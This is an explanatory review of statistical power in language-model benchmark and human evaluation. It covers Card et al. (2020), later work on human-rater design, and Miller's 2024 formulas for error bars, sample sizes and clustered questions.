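# Statistical power in language model evaluation: Card et al. (2020) and the work that followed

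## What statistical power is, and how model comparisons were tested before 2020

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference. It is most useful before an experiment starts, when researchers can use it to calculate how many patients or test questions they need. Public health researchers routinely plan for a power of 80%. Researchers who compare language systems began using the idea late. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) argued in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that many comparisons in their field used too few test items or human raters to detect the improvements they reported. In 2024, Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic published formulas for error bars and sample sizes that suit current language models.

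### A two-point lead

Model A answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and model B answers 82%. Is B better?

If model B outscores model A on 1,000 test questions, B is better on those questions, and no statistical test is needed to show it. But hardly anyone cares about those particular questions, which stand in for a much larger population of similar ones. On a different 1,000, B might have led by four points, or A by one. Card and colleagues point out that a researcher could also make a broader claim about two training methods, which would have to account for variation between training runs as well. This section considers the claim researchers usually make, which is about two finished models and the larger population of questions.

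A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the true difference between two models' scores is zero. The true difference is the difference that an unlimited supply of questions would show. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below the significance level, a threshold the researcher fixes in advance (usually 5%), the difference counts as significant.

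The test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a finding of a difference where there is none, and the significance level limits how often that happens. A false negative is a failure to detect a difference that exists. Power is one minus the probability of a false negative. Choosing a significance level does not guarantee high power, because power also depends on the size of the true difference and the noise in the measurement.

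The usual measure of that noise is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Suppose the standard error of the gap between A and B is 1.5 points. Averages over many questions closely follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, here from −0.9 to 4.9 points, so B could be about a point worse than A or nearly five points better. If the researcher repeated the exercise many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. B's lead is not significant, because this interval includes zero.

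### What makes a difference detectable

Card and colleagues open with a hypothetical comparison of two dialogue systems in which 65% of all people prefer system B. An experimenter asks a sample of people which system they prefer and tests whether the share preferring B differs from one half. More than 80% of samples of 100 people would give a significant result, but only about 30% of samples of 25 would.

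In a sample of 100, at least 61 people must choose B for the result to be significant in B's favour. On average 65 will, give or take about five, so most samples reach significance. In a sample of 25, at least 18 people (72%) must choose B, but on average only about 16 will. The result is therefore significant only when the sample happens to favour B more strongly than the population does.

A larger true difference also increases power. If 75% of people preferred B, a sample of 25 would detect the preference about 73% of the time. Less variation between observations increases power too, which is why a paired comparison, where both models answer the same questions, usually has more power than a comparison on separate sets. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores, so it affects the difference between them less. A stricter significance level lowers power, since it prevents some false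 positives but causes more false negatives.

For any estimate that follows the normal curve, a single formula ties these together:

power ≈ Φ(D / SE − 1.96)

D is the true difference, SE is the standard error, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The formula ignores the small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the power is Φ(0), or 50%. An observed difference must be at least that large to be significant, and the estimates scatter evenly around the true difference, so half of them fall short.

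A test has 80% power when only a fifth of the estimates would fall below the significance threshold. On a normal curve, the true difference must then be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, which is itself 1.96 standard errors above zero. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that an experiment would detect with 80% power, is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For models A and B, this is 4.2 points. If B's true lead is two points, a test of this size has about a 27% chance of detecting it.

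The standard error equals σ/√n, where n is the number of questions and σ measures how much the difference varies from question to question. Halving the minimum detectable effect therefore takes four times as many questions. With 4,000 questions, the standard error in the example falls to 0.75 points and the minimum detectable effect to 2.1. Reducing that effect to a tenth of its original value would take 100,000 questions. Stricter standards require smaller increases in the number of questions. Raising power from 80% to 90% increases the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.24 and requires about a third more questions, while using a 1% significance level and keeping power at 80% requires about 50% more.

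### What low power does to positive results

Low power makes a test more likely to miss real differences, and it also makes the test's significant results less trustworthy. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) explains why.

In the 1,000-question test, B's true lead is two points, but an observed lead must be at least 2.9 points to be significant. Every significant result in B's favour therefore overstates the lead by at least 0.9 points, and the average lead among these results is 3.9 points, nearly double the true one. The same happens in the dialogue example, where the true share preferring B is 65%. Among samples of 25 people that reach significance, the average share is about 76%. With 100 people, it falls to between 66% and 67%.

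Gelman and Carlin describe two kinds of error in significant results. Type M (magnitude) error is the average factor by which these results exaggerate the true difference, and Type S (sign) error is the probability that a significant result points in the wrong direction. Both can be calculated from the same normal curve as power.

| True difference, in standard errors | Power | Exaggeration error | Sign error |
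|---|---|---|---|
| 2.80 | 80% | 1.12 | about 1 in a million |
| 1.96 | 50% | 1.4 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.00 | 17% | 2.5 | about 1% |
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 | about 5% |

Exaggeration becomes a problem once power drops below 50%, and sign errors once it drops below about 10%. Gelman and Carlin's example of a published study this weak is a 2007 survey of 2,972 people, which was far too small a sample for the effect being studied. It reported that the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else, a significant difference with a p-value of .015. The standard error was 3.3 percentage points, so only a gap above about 6.5 points could have been significant, but the known influences on the sex ratio at birth mostly shift it by about one point. If the true difference were one point, a significant result would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign and would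 overstate the effect eightfold on average. At 0.3 points, which Gelman and Carlin thought more realistic, the chance of a wrong sign rises to 40% and the average overstatement to 25-fold.

Lakens et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that these two error rates help neither to design a study nor to interpret one, and are useful mainly for teaching and for discussing studies that fell short of good practice. They would prefer researchers to report the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed difference that could have been significant (2.9 points for models A and B), and to test against a minimum difference worth caring about instead of against exactly zero. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, also cites Gelman's remark that the calculations have "rhetorical value" and are not a method he would use in practice. The disagreement is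 about what to report. Lakens and his co-authors do not deny that selecting significant results inflates the measured differences, which is what matters to a reader of benchmark results.

### Power computed after the fact

After an experiment, especially a disappointing one, many researchers have calculated its power by putting the observed difference into the power formula as if it were the true difference. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. B's observed lead of two points, with a standard error of 1.5, gives a p-value of .18 and an observed power of 27%. Any other experiment with the same kind of test and a p-value of .18 also has an observed power of 27%, whatever it measured and however many observations it used. A result exactly on the 5% threshold always has an observed power of about 50%.

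Worse, advocates of observed power interpreted it backwards. Of two non-significant results, the one with the higher observed power has the lower p-value, and so provides more evidence *against* the null hypothesis. But the advocates held that if a result was non-significant despite high observed power, the null hypothesis was probably true or close to it.

A subtler mistake is to use the minimum detectable effect in the same way, by concluding from a nonsignificant result that the true difference must be smaller. The 1,000-question test would detect a true 4.2-point lead 80% of the time, but its nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a lead that large for B, because the confidence interval extends to 4.9 points. Hoenig and Heisey recommend using the interval rather than power to interpret a result. To show that two models are practically equal, an evaluator should choose in advance a margin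 too small to matter and check that the interval lies entirely inside it (a 90% interval is enough for a test at the 5% level).

The objection to observed power concerns where the assumed difference comes from more than when the calculation is done. Gelman and Carlin recommend design calculations after the data are in, provided that the true difference comes from outside the study, as the one-point figure for sex ratios did. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) goes further and objects to treating power analysis as always desirable before a study and suspect after it. This has some merit, since a plan that takes its expected difference from a small pilot study with exciting results will be too optimistic, even though it is made before the main study. But observed power still adds no information beyond the p-value.

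### Significance testing in language research before 2020

Well before 2020, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, had good advice on significance tests, but nearly all of it was about testing results they already had.

The standard score in machine translation, BLEU, measures the overlap of word sequences between a system's output and a reference translation. It is computed over the whole test set rather than averaged over sentences, so the textbook standard error does not apply. *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) addressed this with the paired bootstrap. The researcher draws sentences at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, to make a new set of the same size, then scores both systems on it. This is repeated perhaps 1,000 times, and if one system wins at least 95% of the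 time, its lead counts as significant.

To check the method, Koehn took systems that translated different European languages into English and scored them on 30,000 sentences, enough to treat the result as the truth. He then split the sentences into small test sets and counted how often the bootstrap correctly identified the better system. These counts are estimates of power, though he presented them as a validation of the bootstrap. A true gap of 2.0 BLEU points was significant in 31% of 100-sentence tests, 65% of 300-sentence tests and 96% of 600-sentence tests. When the true gap was 0.5 points, 12 of a hundred 300-sentence tests significantly favored the better system and one significantly favored the worse. With 100 sentences, 7% of tests favored the better system and 2% the worse, so more than a fifth of the significant results had the wrong sign. Even tests with 3,000 sentences detected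 the gap only 30% of the time, although that figure comes from just ten test sets.

Koehn also found that 300 consecutive sentences made a much less reliable test than 300 sentences spread across the collection. One system's scores ranged from 21 to 37 on consecutive blocks but only from 27 to 31 on the spread-out samples, because neighbouring sentences share a topic and style.

Other researchers worked on the choice of test. Riezler and Maxwell (2005) wanted significance tests to be "powerful and yet accurate", treating power as a property of the statistical method without considering the size of the test set. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, came closer to addressing how large a test set should be. They examined the field's rules of thumb, such as the belief that a gain of about 0.5 BLEU is significant. According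 to 2013 reading-group notes from UFAL, a linguistics institute at Charles University in Prague, they found such rules fairly accurate for a test set of a given size and kind. On 2,034 sentences of German–English news, the threshold was 0.37 BLEU for unrelated systems and 0.28 for related ones, whose similar outputs make the difference in scores less variable. Larger test sets lowered the threshold, and according to the notes, organisers of a shared competition need to know how large a test set must be to detect small gains. Such a threshold is still a poor planning target, because a system whose true gain equals it will pass only about half the time.

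In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018) checked how often the long papers of ACL 2017, a leading conference in the field, reported significance tests. Of 180 papers with experiments, 63 reported a test, but 21 of those did not name it and another six used an unsuitable one. The share reporting a test was higher in a leading journal, at 18 of 33 papers. Dror and colleagues discuss power, but as a reason to prefer one test over another for data already collected.

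Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, described power analysis as "rarely used in the NLP field", though psychology and clinical medicine regarded it as good or standard practice. They built a toolkit that calculates how large a test set should be. They also warned that a large enough test set will make even a trivial difference statistically significant, because two systems almost never perform exactly alike. Researchers therefore still have to decide how large a difference is worth detecting.

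## Card et al. 2020: simulating power and finding it too low

The normal-curve formula for power needs a standard error, which is often hard to work out in language research. BLEU is not an average over sentences, and human raters differ from one another in several ways at once. Card and colleagues therefore estimate power by simulation, which works for any significance test that a computer can run:

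1. Choose the number of test items, the significance level and the test to use on the real results.
2. Assume a true difference between the systems, and values for anything else that affects the data, such as how much raters vary.
3. Generate an artificial dataset of the planned size under those assumptions.
4. Run the test on it, and record whether the result is significant and in the right direction.
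5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The share of successes is the estimated power.

For the two dialogue systems, step 3 amounts to 100 tosses of a coin that lands on B 65% of the time. The computation takes minutes on a laptop. Step 2 is the hard part because nobody knows the true difference before the experiment, so Card and colleagues recommend repeating the simulation for a range of plausible differences.

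### Counting only the disagreements

A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, gives no hint about which is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for comparing two models' accuracy on the same questions, ignores such questions. If only the new model is right on b questions and only the old one on c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84, the square of 1.96. A simulation therefore needs just two assumptions, the gain in accuracy and the agreement rate, which is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong.

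Card and colleagues work through an example with a test set of 500 questions, where a new model is expected to gain two percentage points over an old one and the two agree on 90% of questions. The new model must then be the only one right on 6% of questions, and the old model on 4%. In a typical test, those shares come to 30 and 20 questions, which gives a statistic of 100/50 = 2.0, well short of the 3.84 needed for significance. The power is only about 25%, and significant results overstate the gain 1.9-fold on average. With 2,000 questions, the typical split is 120 to 80, the statistic is 8.0, and the power is nearly 80%.

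A higher agreement rate does the same work as more questions. If the models agreed on 97.5% of questions, a two-point gain would mean 2.25% against 0.25%, and 500 questions would be enough. For small gains, the standard error of the difference is close to √((1 − agreement rate)/n), so

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.80 × √((1 − agreement rate)/n)

With 500 questions, this comes to 4.0 points at 90% agreement and 2.0 points at 97.5%. Testing the models on separate questions loses this advantage. If their true accuracies were 64% and 66%, each model would need about four and a half times as many questions as in the paired comparison at 90% agreement.

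### The GLUE leaderboard

Card and colleagues applied this to GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard. They took 14 papers on models that scored at least as well as BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and labelled 119 accuracy comparisons. In 57 of these, the original researchers had claimed an improvement on the best earlier result. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, and readers cannot tell from published accuracies alone how often two models agree.

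To fill that gap, Card and colleagues obtained the test-set predictions of ten strong models and compared them in pairs. A regression on these pairs gave

agreement rate ≈ 0.41 + 0.58 × lower accuracy − 0.47 × gain

where the lower accuracy is that of the weaker model. The fit was very close (R² = 0.97). On MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, the best model scored 92.0%. The regression gives an agreement rate of about 94%, and with 1,725 test items the minimum detectable effect is 1.6 points.

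A second regression predicted the gain from the task and the baseline accuracy (the previous best score). Gains shrank by about a quarter of a point for each extra point of baseline accuracy, but the fit was looser than in the first regression (R² = 0.69). The table gives results as of May 2020, with all effects and gains in percentage points.

| Test set | Items | Minimum detectable effect | Mean claimed gain | Predicted next gain |
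|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 | −1.17 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| MNLI, matched (whether one sentence implies another) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

On the three smallest sets, the average claimed gain was far below what the test could reliably detect. The larger sets look adequate by the same comparison, but their averages include big early jumps such as BERT's. Among the GLUE accuracy tasks, only QNLI still had a test set large enough to reliably detect the predicted next gain. These predictions are rough, though. The one for WNLI is negative, which is impossible for a new best result.

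For the 57 claimed improvements, Card and colleagues predicted each comparison's gain and agreement rate from all the others. Only 46% had a predicted power of at least 80%. About 51% would have been significant given the reported gain, and 37% met both conditions. The average predicted power was 70%, but a quarter of the comparisons had 41% or less, and another quarter had close to 100%. The 46% figure describes what a researcher could have expected before running the test, so it doesn't mean that the other claims were false.

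SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, allowed a more direct check. Its creators supplied agreement statistics for 144 submitted models on both the hidden test set and the validation set, which developers can use while building a model. Card and colleagues compared each submission with the best earlier one, calculating power from the validation results before looking at the test results. Of 143 submissions, 19 had at least 80% power, and 14 of those 19 (74%) were significantly better than the best earlier model on the test set.

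That is consistent with the method working, but 19 cases are too few to show much, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 49% to 91%. The other 124 submissions are stronger evidence, because only three of them were significantly better, and newer submissions beat each of those within five days. The check also had favourable conditions, because differences between models on the validation set correlated almost perfectly with those on the test set (r = 0.99), which would not happen if developers had tuned heavily on the validation questions.

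### Translation and human ratings

For translation, Card and colleagues based their power analysis on a randomization test. It swaps the two systems' outputs for a random subset of sentences, recalculates the difference in BLEU, and repeats this thousands of times to show how large a difference chance alone can produce. They found that swapping many sentences together changes the BLEU difference by very nearly the sum of the changes from swapping each one alone. An artificial test set can therefore be a list of these individual changes, which avoids the impractical task of simulating whole translations.

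Card et al. estimated the distribution of those numbers from four comparisons of English–German systems. The swap changed nothing for 9% to 19% of sentences, and the remaining effects followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal curve. On a typical test set of 2,000 sentences, a true gain of one BLEU point had about a 75% chance of being detected. With the same settings, a half-point gain would have only about a 26% chance, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 9,000 sentences. These figures may not hold for other language pairs.

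Human evaluation was worse. Card and colleagues searched the papers of EMNLP 2019, a leading conference in the field, and found 97 experiments with human raters, of which only 24% reported any significance test. They analysed 117 comparisons from 41 papers that used the most common method, in which people score each text on a scale such as 1 to 5. In 69% of cases, the raters scored 100 items or fewer. Each item usually received three ratings, but for about a third of the experiments, the paper did not state the number.

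To simulate experiments with human raters, Card et al. fitted mixed-effects models to several large sets of ratings. These models are regressions that separate the variation between raters, the variation between items and the leftover noise. All scores were put on a scale from 0 to 1. With the variation found in most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items were enough to detect only true differences of 0.2 or more, which is 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with unusually consistent ratings, detecting a difference of 0.05 on 100 items required ten or more ratings per item.

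More items would not have solved this, because raters in the high-variation setting differ considerably in how much they favour one system over the other. Three raters therefore give a poor estimate of the average preference, and the minimum detectable effect stays at about 0.18 even with unlimited items. This limit depends on the simulation's assumption that the same three people rate everything, whereas many real studies spread the items over a larger group.

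### Recommendations and limits

Card and colleagues ask researchers to run a power analysis before an evaluation and to consider whether a comparison with low power is worth running. They suggest choosing the size of a new test set according to the smallest gain it needs to detect, and either enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them. They also want developers to release their final models, or leaderboard organisers to publish every model's validation predictions, so that others can calculate agreement rates. For human evaluations, they recommend writing an analysis plan in advance and sharing the anonymised raw ratings.

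Card et al. acknowledge that every power estimate depends on an assumed effect, and that their estimates for past work come from regressions that may not suit other datasets. They also considered only one task at a time, not claims of improvement across several. They accept that null-hypothesis testing is disputed, but keep it because most comparisons in the field already use it, whether or not the researchers say so.

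The most far-reaching limit of Card et al.'s calculations is that they cover finished models but not training methods. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, overcame this limit for one model by training BERT 25 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training data. Their "Multi-Bootstrap" randomly resamples both the trained copies and the test questions, so its confidence intervals account for variation in both. Each copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips, so the approach is hard to extend to much larger models.

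### How large a test set should be

NLPStatTest, the toolkit from Zhu and colleagues, calculates sample sizes for a t-test but does not include McNemar's test. One of its options for estimating power after an experiment is to resample the observed scores, which gives observed power when the new samples are the same size as the original.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Samuel Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, and George Dahl of Google made adequate power one of four requirements for a good benchmark. By then, the best systems were already close to or above human scores on all nine GLUE tasks. Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%. They estimate that a few thousand questions would be enough to detect the gain from 80% to 81%, but that detecting the smaller gain would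 take about a hundred times as many.

The hundredfold figure assumes that the agreement rate stays the same, but models agree more often as their accuracy rises. Two models with about 98% accuracy can disagree on at most 4% of questions, and the GLUE regression predicts that they disagree on 1.6%, compared with 12.5% for models at about 80%. With those rates, the formula for the minimum detectable effect gives roughly 10,000 questions for the gain at 80% and 125,000 for the gain at 98%, about thirteen times as many. Most benchmarks still contain far fewer than 125,000 questions, which supports Bowman and Dahl's main point that test sets must become much harder or much larger.

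Harder questions are the cheaper option, but Bowman and Dahl warn against collecting only questions that some reference model gets wrong. A new model can score well on such questions if its mistakes differ from the reference model's, even if it doesn't make fewer overall.

### Better use of human raters

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, corrected the human-rating simulations. A linear model treats the step from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" as equal to the step from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent", but raters may not. Howcroft and Rieser used an ordinal model, in which each rating covers a range of some underlying quality and the ranges can differ in width. They also replaced Card and colleagues' method of calculating p-values, which the makers of the software advise against, and gave each simulated rater 25 items instead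 of all of them.

The ordinal model detected more true differences in every setting, and with 50 items it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100. The advantage was greatest for small differences and noisy ratings. In the datasets they examined, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were small enough that a study with 100 items and three ratings per text would generally need the ordinal model to reach 80% power. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they generated the artificial ratings from an ordinal model. They also ran only 100 simulations per setting, so individual power estimates could be off by up to ten points. Still, switching to the ordinal model requires no new ratings.

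In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) measured power on real evaluations, using about 22,000 human annotations of machine-written summaries. They grouped pairs of systems by the gap in their ROUGE scores, which automatically measure word overlap with a reference summary. For gaps of one to two points, power was about 20% with 100 summaries and about 50% with 500. Recent studies had typically used 50 to 100.

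The largest collection came from Microsoft's translation teams, who ran 4,004 comparisons over two years, with about 600 human judgments per system on a scale from 0 to 100. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, found that for most language pairs, fewer than half of the comparisons were significant. For English to French, the observed gap had to be about 3.8 points before 95% of comparisons reached significance, but the median gap was 1.2. They call the 3.8 points a minimum detectable effect, but it refers to observed gaps, not true ones, so it is closer to the critical effect size that Lakens and his co-authors recommend reporting.

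Wei and colleagues also looked for ways to use fewer judgments. Using automatic scores to reduce noise usually made each judgment only as informative as about 1.2 judgments without them, when many comparisons needed at least twice as many judgments. Stopping early worked better. They planned three checks, with a stricter significance threshold at each to keep false positives at 5%, and also stopped when a p-value above 0.5 suggested a significant result was unlikely. In simulations, this matched the average power of 1,200 judgments with about 990. However, it has less power to detect the smallest differences, because it tends to abandon those comparisons.

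When two systems are very close, a small human evaluation may be less reliable than an automatic score. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, explain that human judgments are right on average but noisy, while automatic scores are biased but less variable. If the bias is small, the automatic score picks the better system more often. They found this in translation, where the best automatic score contradicted the human verdict on about 10% of system pairs. In summarization the figure was about 30%, almost all of it due to bias, so researchers there cannot rely on automatic scores in the same way.

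Some researchers did begin to plan their sample sizes in advance. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), a study of software that sorts documents by topic, cited Card and colleagues and used a simulation to set a minimum of 15 raters per topic, aiming for 90% power.

Later work suggests that subjective ratings need even more raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, treated disagreement between raters as part of what an evaluation should measure, and found that for many metrics even five to ten ratings per item were too few. With a fixed budget, rating fewer items as many as 100 times each could give more reproducible results. Their simulation treated ratings as anonymous. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked each rater across items, which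 raised p-values and, on one dataset, increased the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100.

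## Miller's 2024 formulas for error bars and sample size, and later tests of them

The classifiers on the GLUE leaderboard normally gave the same answer to the same question every time. A generative language model produces its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Its score therefore contains answer noise, from the answers it happened to give, as well as question noise, from the questions that happened to be in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas that cover both.

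Miller splits the score on question i into two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the model would get on that question over unlimited attempts, and ε_i is the random difference between the score on one attempt and that average. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, x_i is 0.7, and ε_i is 0.3 after a success and −0.7 after a failure. The variance of the scores is the variance of x across questions (question noise) plus the average variance of ε (answer noise).

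### Which questions the score is about

Miller assumes that the questions in a test are drawn at random from an unlimited, unseen population. The score then estimates a general skill, and the choice of questions adds error even if nobody ever writes any others. But the error bars cover only random error. If benchmark writers prefer questions that are easy to grade, the population consists of similar questions, and adding more of them will not make the test more like the work that people want done.

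A researcher can instead make a claim about the fixed test alone. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Question noise does not affect benchmark accuracy, so the usual standard error is too large for it. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

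Even a claim about only the questions on the test needs error bars if the models' answers vary between runs. A two-point lead on 1,000 questions establishes which model is better on those questions only if both models would give the same answers again. To measure this variation directly, an evaluator needs at least two answers to some of the questions.

Keller and colleagues also fitted mixed-effects models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Mixed-effects models estimate the difficulty of the questions along with the ability of the language models. This approach gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

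### Error bars for a score and for a difference

For n independent questions, the standard error of a model's average score is

SE = √(Var(s)/n)

where Var(s) is the variance of the question scores. If every answer is simply right or wrong, this is almost exactly √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), where s̄ is the average score. A model that scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 points. Miller notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula even for scores with partial credit, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

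To compare models A and B on the same questions, the evaluator takes the difference on each question and applies the same formula:

SE_paired = √(Var(s_A − s_B)/n)

This reduces the variance by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n compared with treating the two scores as independent. The covariance, Cov, is large when the models tend to score low on the same questions.

Miller illustrates this with two fictional models. Galleon leads Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics test, but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 2.7 on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. The 95% intervals for Galleon's lead are 1.2 to 3.8 points on MATH, −7.2 to 1.0 on HumanEval and −6.1 to 0.7 on MGSM, so only the MATH result is significant. Miller says a careful analyst would tend towards the opposite of the first impression, which is that Dreadnought wins two out of three. That goes too far, because the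 HumanEval interval is consistent with a seven-point lead for Dreadnought.

### How many questions, and how many answers to each

Miller's formula for the number of questions is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- δ is the true difference that the test should be able to detect.
- z_{α/2} is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power.
- ω² is the variance of x_A − x_B across questions, which is the question noise in the difference.
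- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single answer from each model.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that each model gives to each question.

The two z values add up to the usual 2.80, so this is the minimum detectable effect formula solved for n, with the variance split into its sources.

Miller's first example assumes no answer noise, an ω² of 1/9 and a target difference of three points. This requires 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Miller incorrectly derives 1/9 by assuming that each model's x values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between models. Those assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions. A correlation of one third would give 1/9.

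The assumption that answers have no noise matters more. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single right-or-wrong answer has an average variance of 1/6. Adding this variance for both models raises the required number of questions from 969 to 3,876.

The other example uses these noisier answers with a test of 198 questions, the size of the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Miller reports that going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5 (the formula gives 13.3 and 7.6). Unlimited answers would only reduce it to 6.6, because repetition doesn't reduce question noise. If more questions were available, 1,980 questions with one answer each would require the same number of answers as 198 with ten, and could detect a difference of 4.2 points. Repeated answers are therefore mainly useful when no more questions are available.

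How much repeated attempts help also depends on the test. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were less consistent across attempts at the same question on "Formal Fallacies", and their performance varied more between questions on "Penguins in a Table", so repeating the questions would reduce the error more on "Formal Fallacies". For either test, the evaluator should average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because ten answers to one question should not be counted as ten independent questions.

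The formula agrees with Card and colleagues' simulations. In their example, the models agree on 90% of questions and the new one scores two points higher. With right-or-wrong scores, the difference on a question is 1, 0 or −1, so its square averages 0.10 and its variance is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996. The formula then gives 7.85 × 0.0996 / 0.02² ≈ 1,950 questions, and Card and colleagues found a power of nearly 80% with 2,000. When each model answers once, the agreement rate includes both kinds of noise. A model whose x values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score differently on a third of the questions if it were run twice.

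### Why a lower temperature does not help

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove answer noise, unless the purpose is to study the model at the lower temperature. The sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at zero the model always chooses the most probable word.

Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions in one word, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At zero temperature, it always answers a question correctly if that probability was above one half, and always incorrectly otherwise. This removes the randomness in each answer but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as with one answer per question at the original temperature, but the evaluator can no longer reduce it by averaging several answers. Setting the temperature to zero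 can also change the average score. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between one third and 1, the score rises from 67% to 75%.

When a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability it assigns to the correct answer as the score. This removes the noise from randomly sampling answers without changing the model's behaviour. When the model has to reason first, he recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores.

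### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume independent questions, but many tests ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into several languages. Koehn had seen the effect in translation, where consecutive sentences made a less reliable test than scattered ones. Miller's correction, which comes from the social sciences, adds a term for clustered questions:

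SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum includes one product for every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole passage, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If all scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as one observation. To compare two models, the evaluator applies the correction to the differences between their scores.

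Miller measured the effect on three tests with Anthropic's models. Standard errors are in points.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

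A ratio of 3.05 means that the 9,622 DROP questions are only as informative as about 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H loses little information, so the number of questions per passage is not enough to determine how much is lost.

Miller also gave a clustered version of the sample-size formula but did not check its predictions against real results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a related rule from survey sampling. If a test takes V problems from each source, the standard error of its score should be √(1 + (V − 1)ρ) times that of an equally long test with one problem per source. Here ρ is the correlation between scores on problems from the same source.

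One of Qiu's datasets was GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of school mathematics problems, made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. A small open model answered the problems. Qiu estimated ρ on a pilot set derived from 15 original questions, then repeatedly drew 100-problem tests from templates based on other questions. The ratios in the table compare each design with one that uses 100 separate templates, and are medians over 20 ways of choosing the pilot set.

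| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Ratio from textbook rule | Ratio from sampling plan | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
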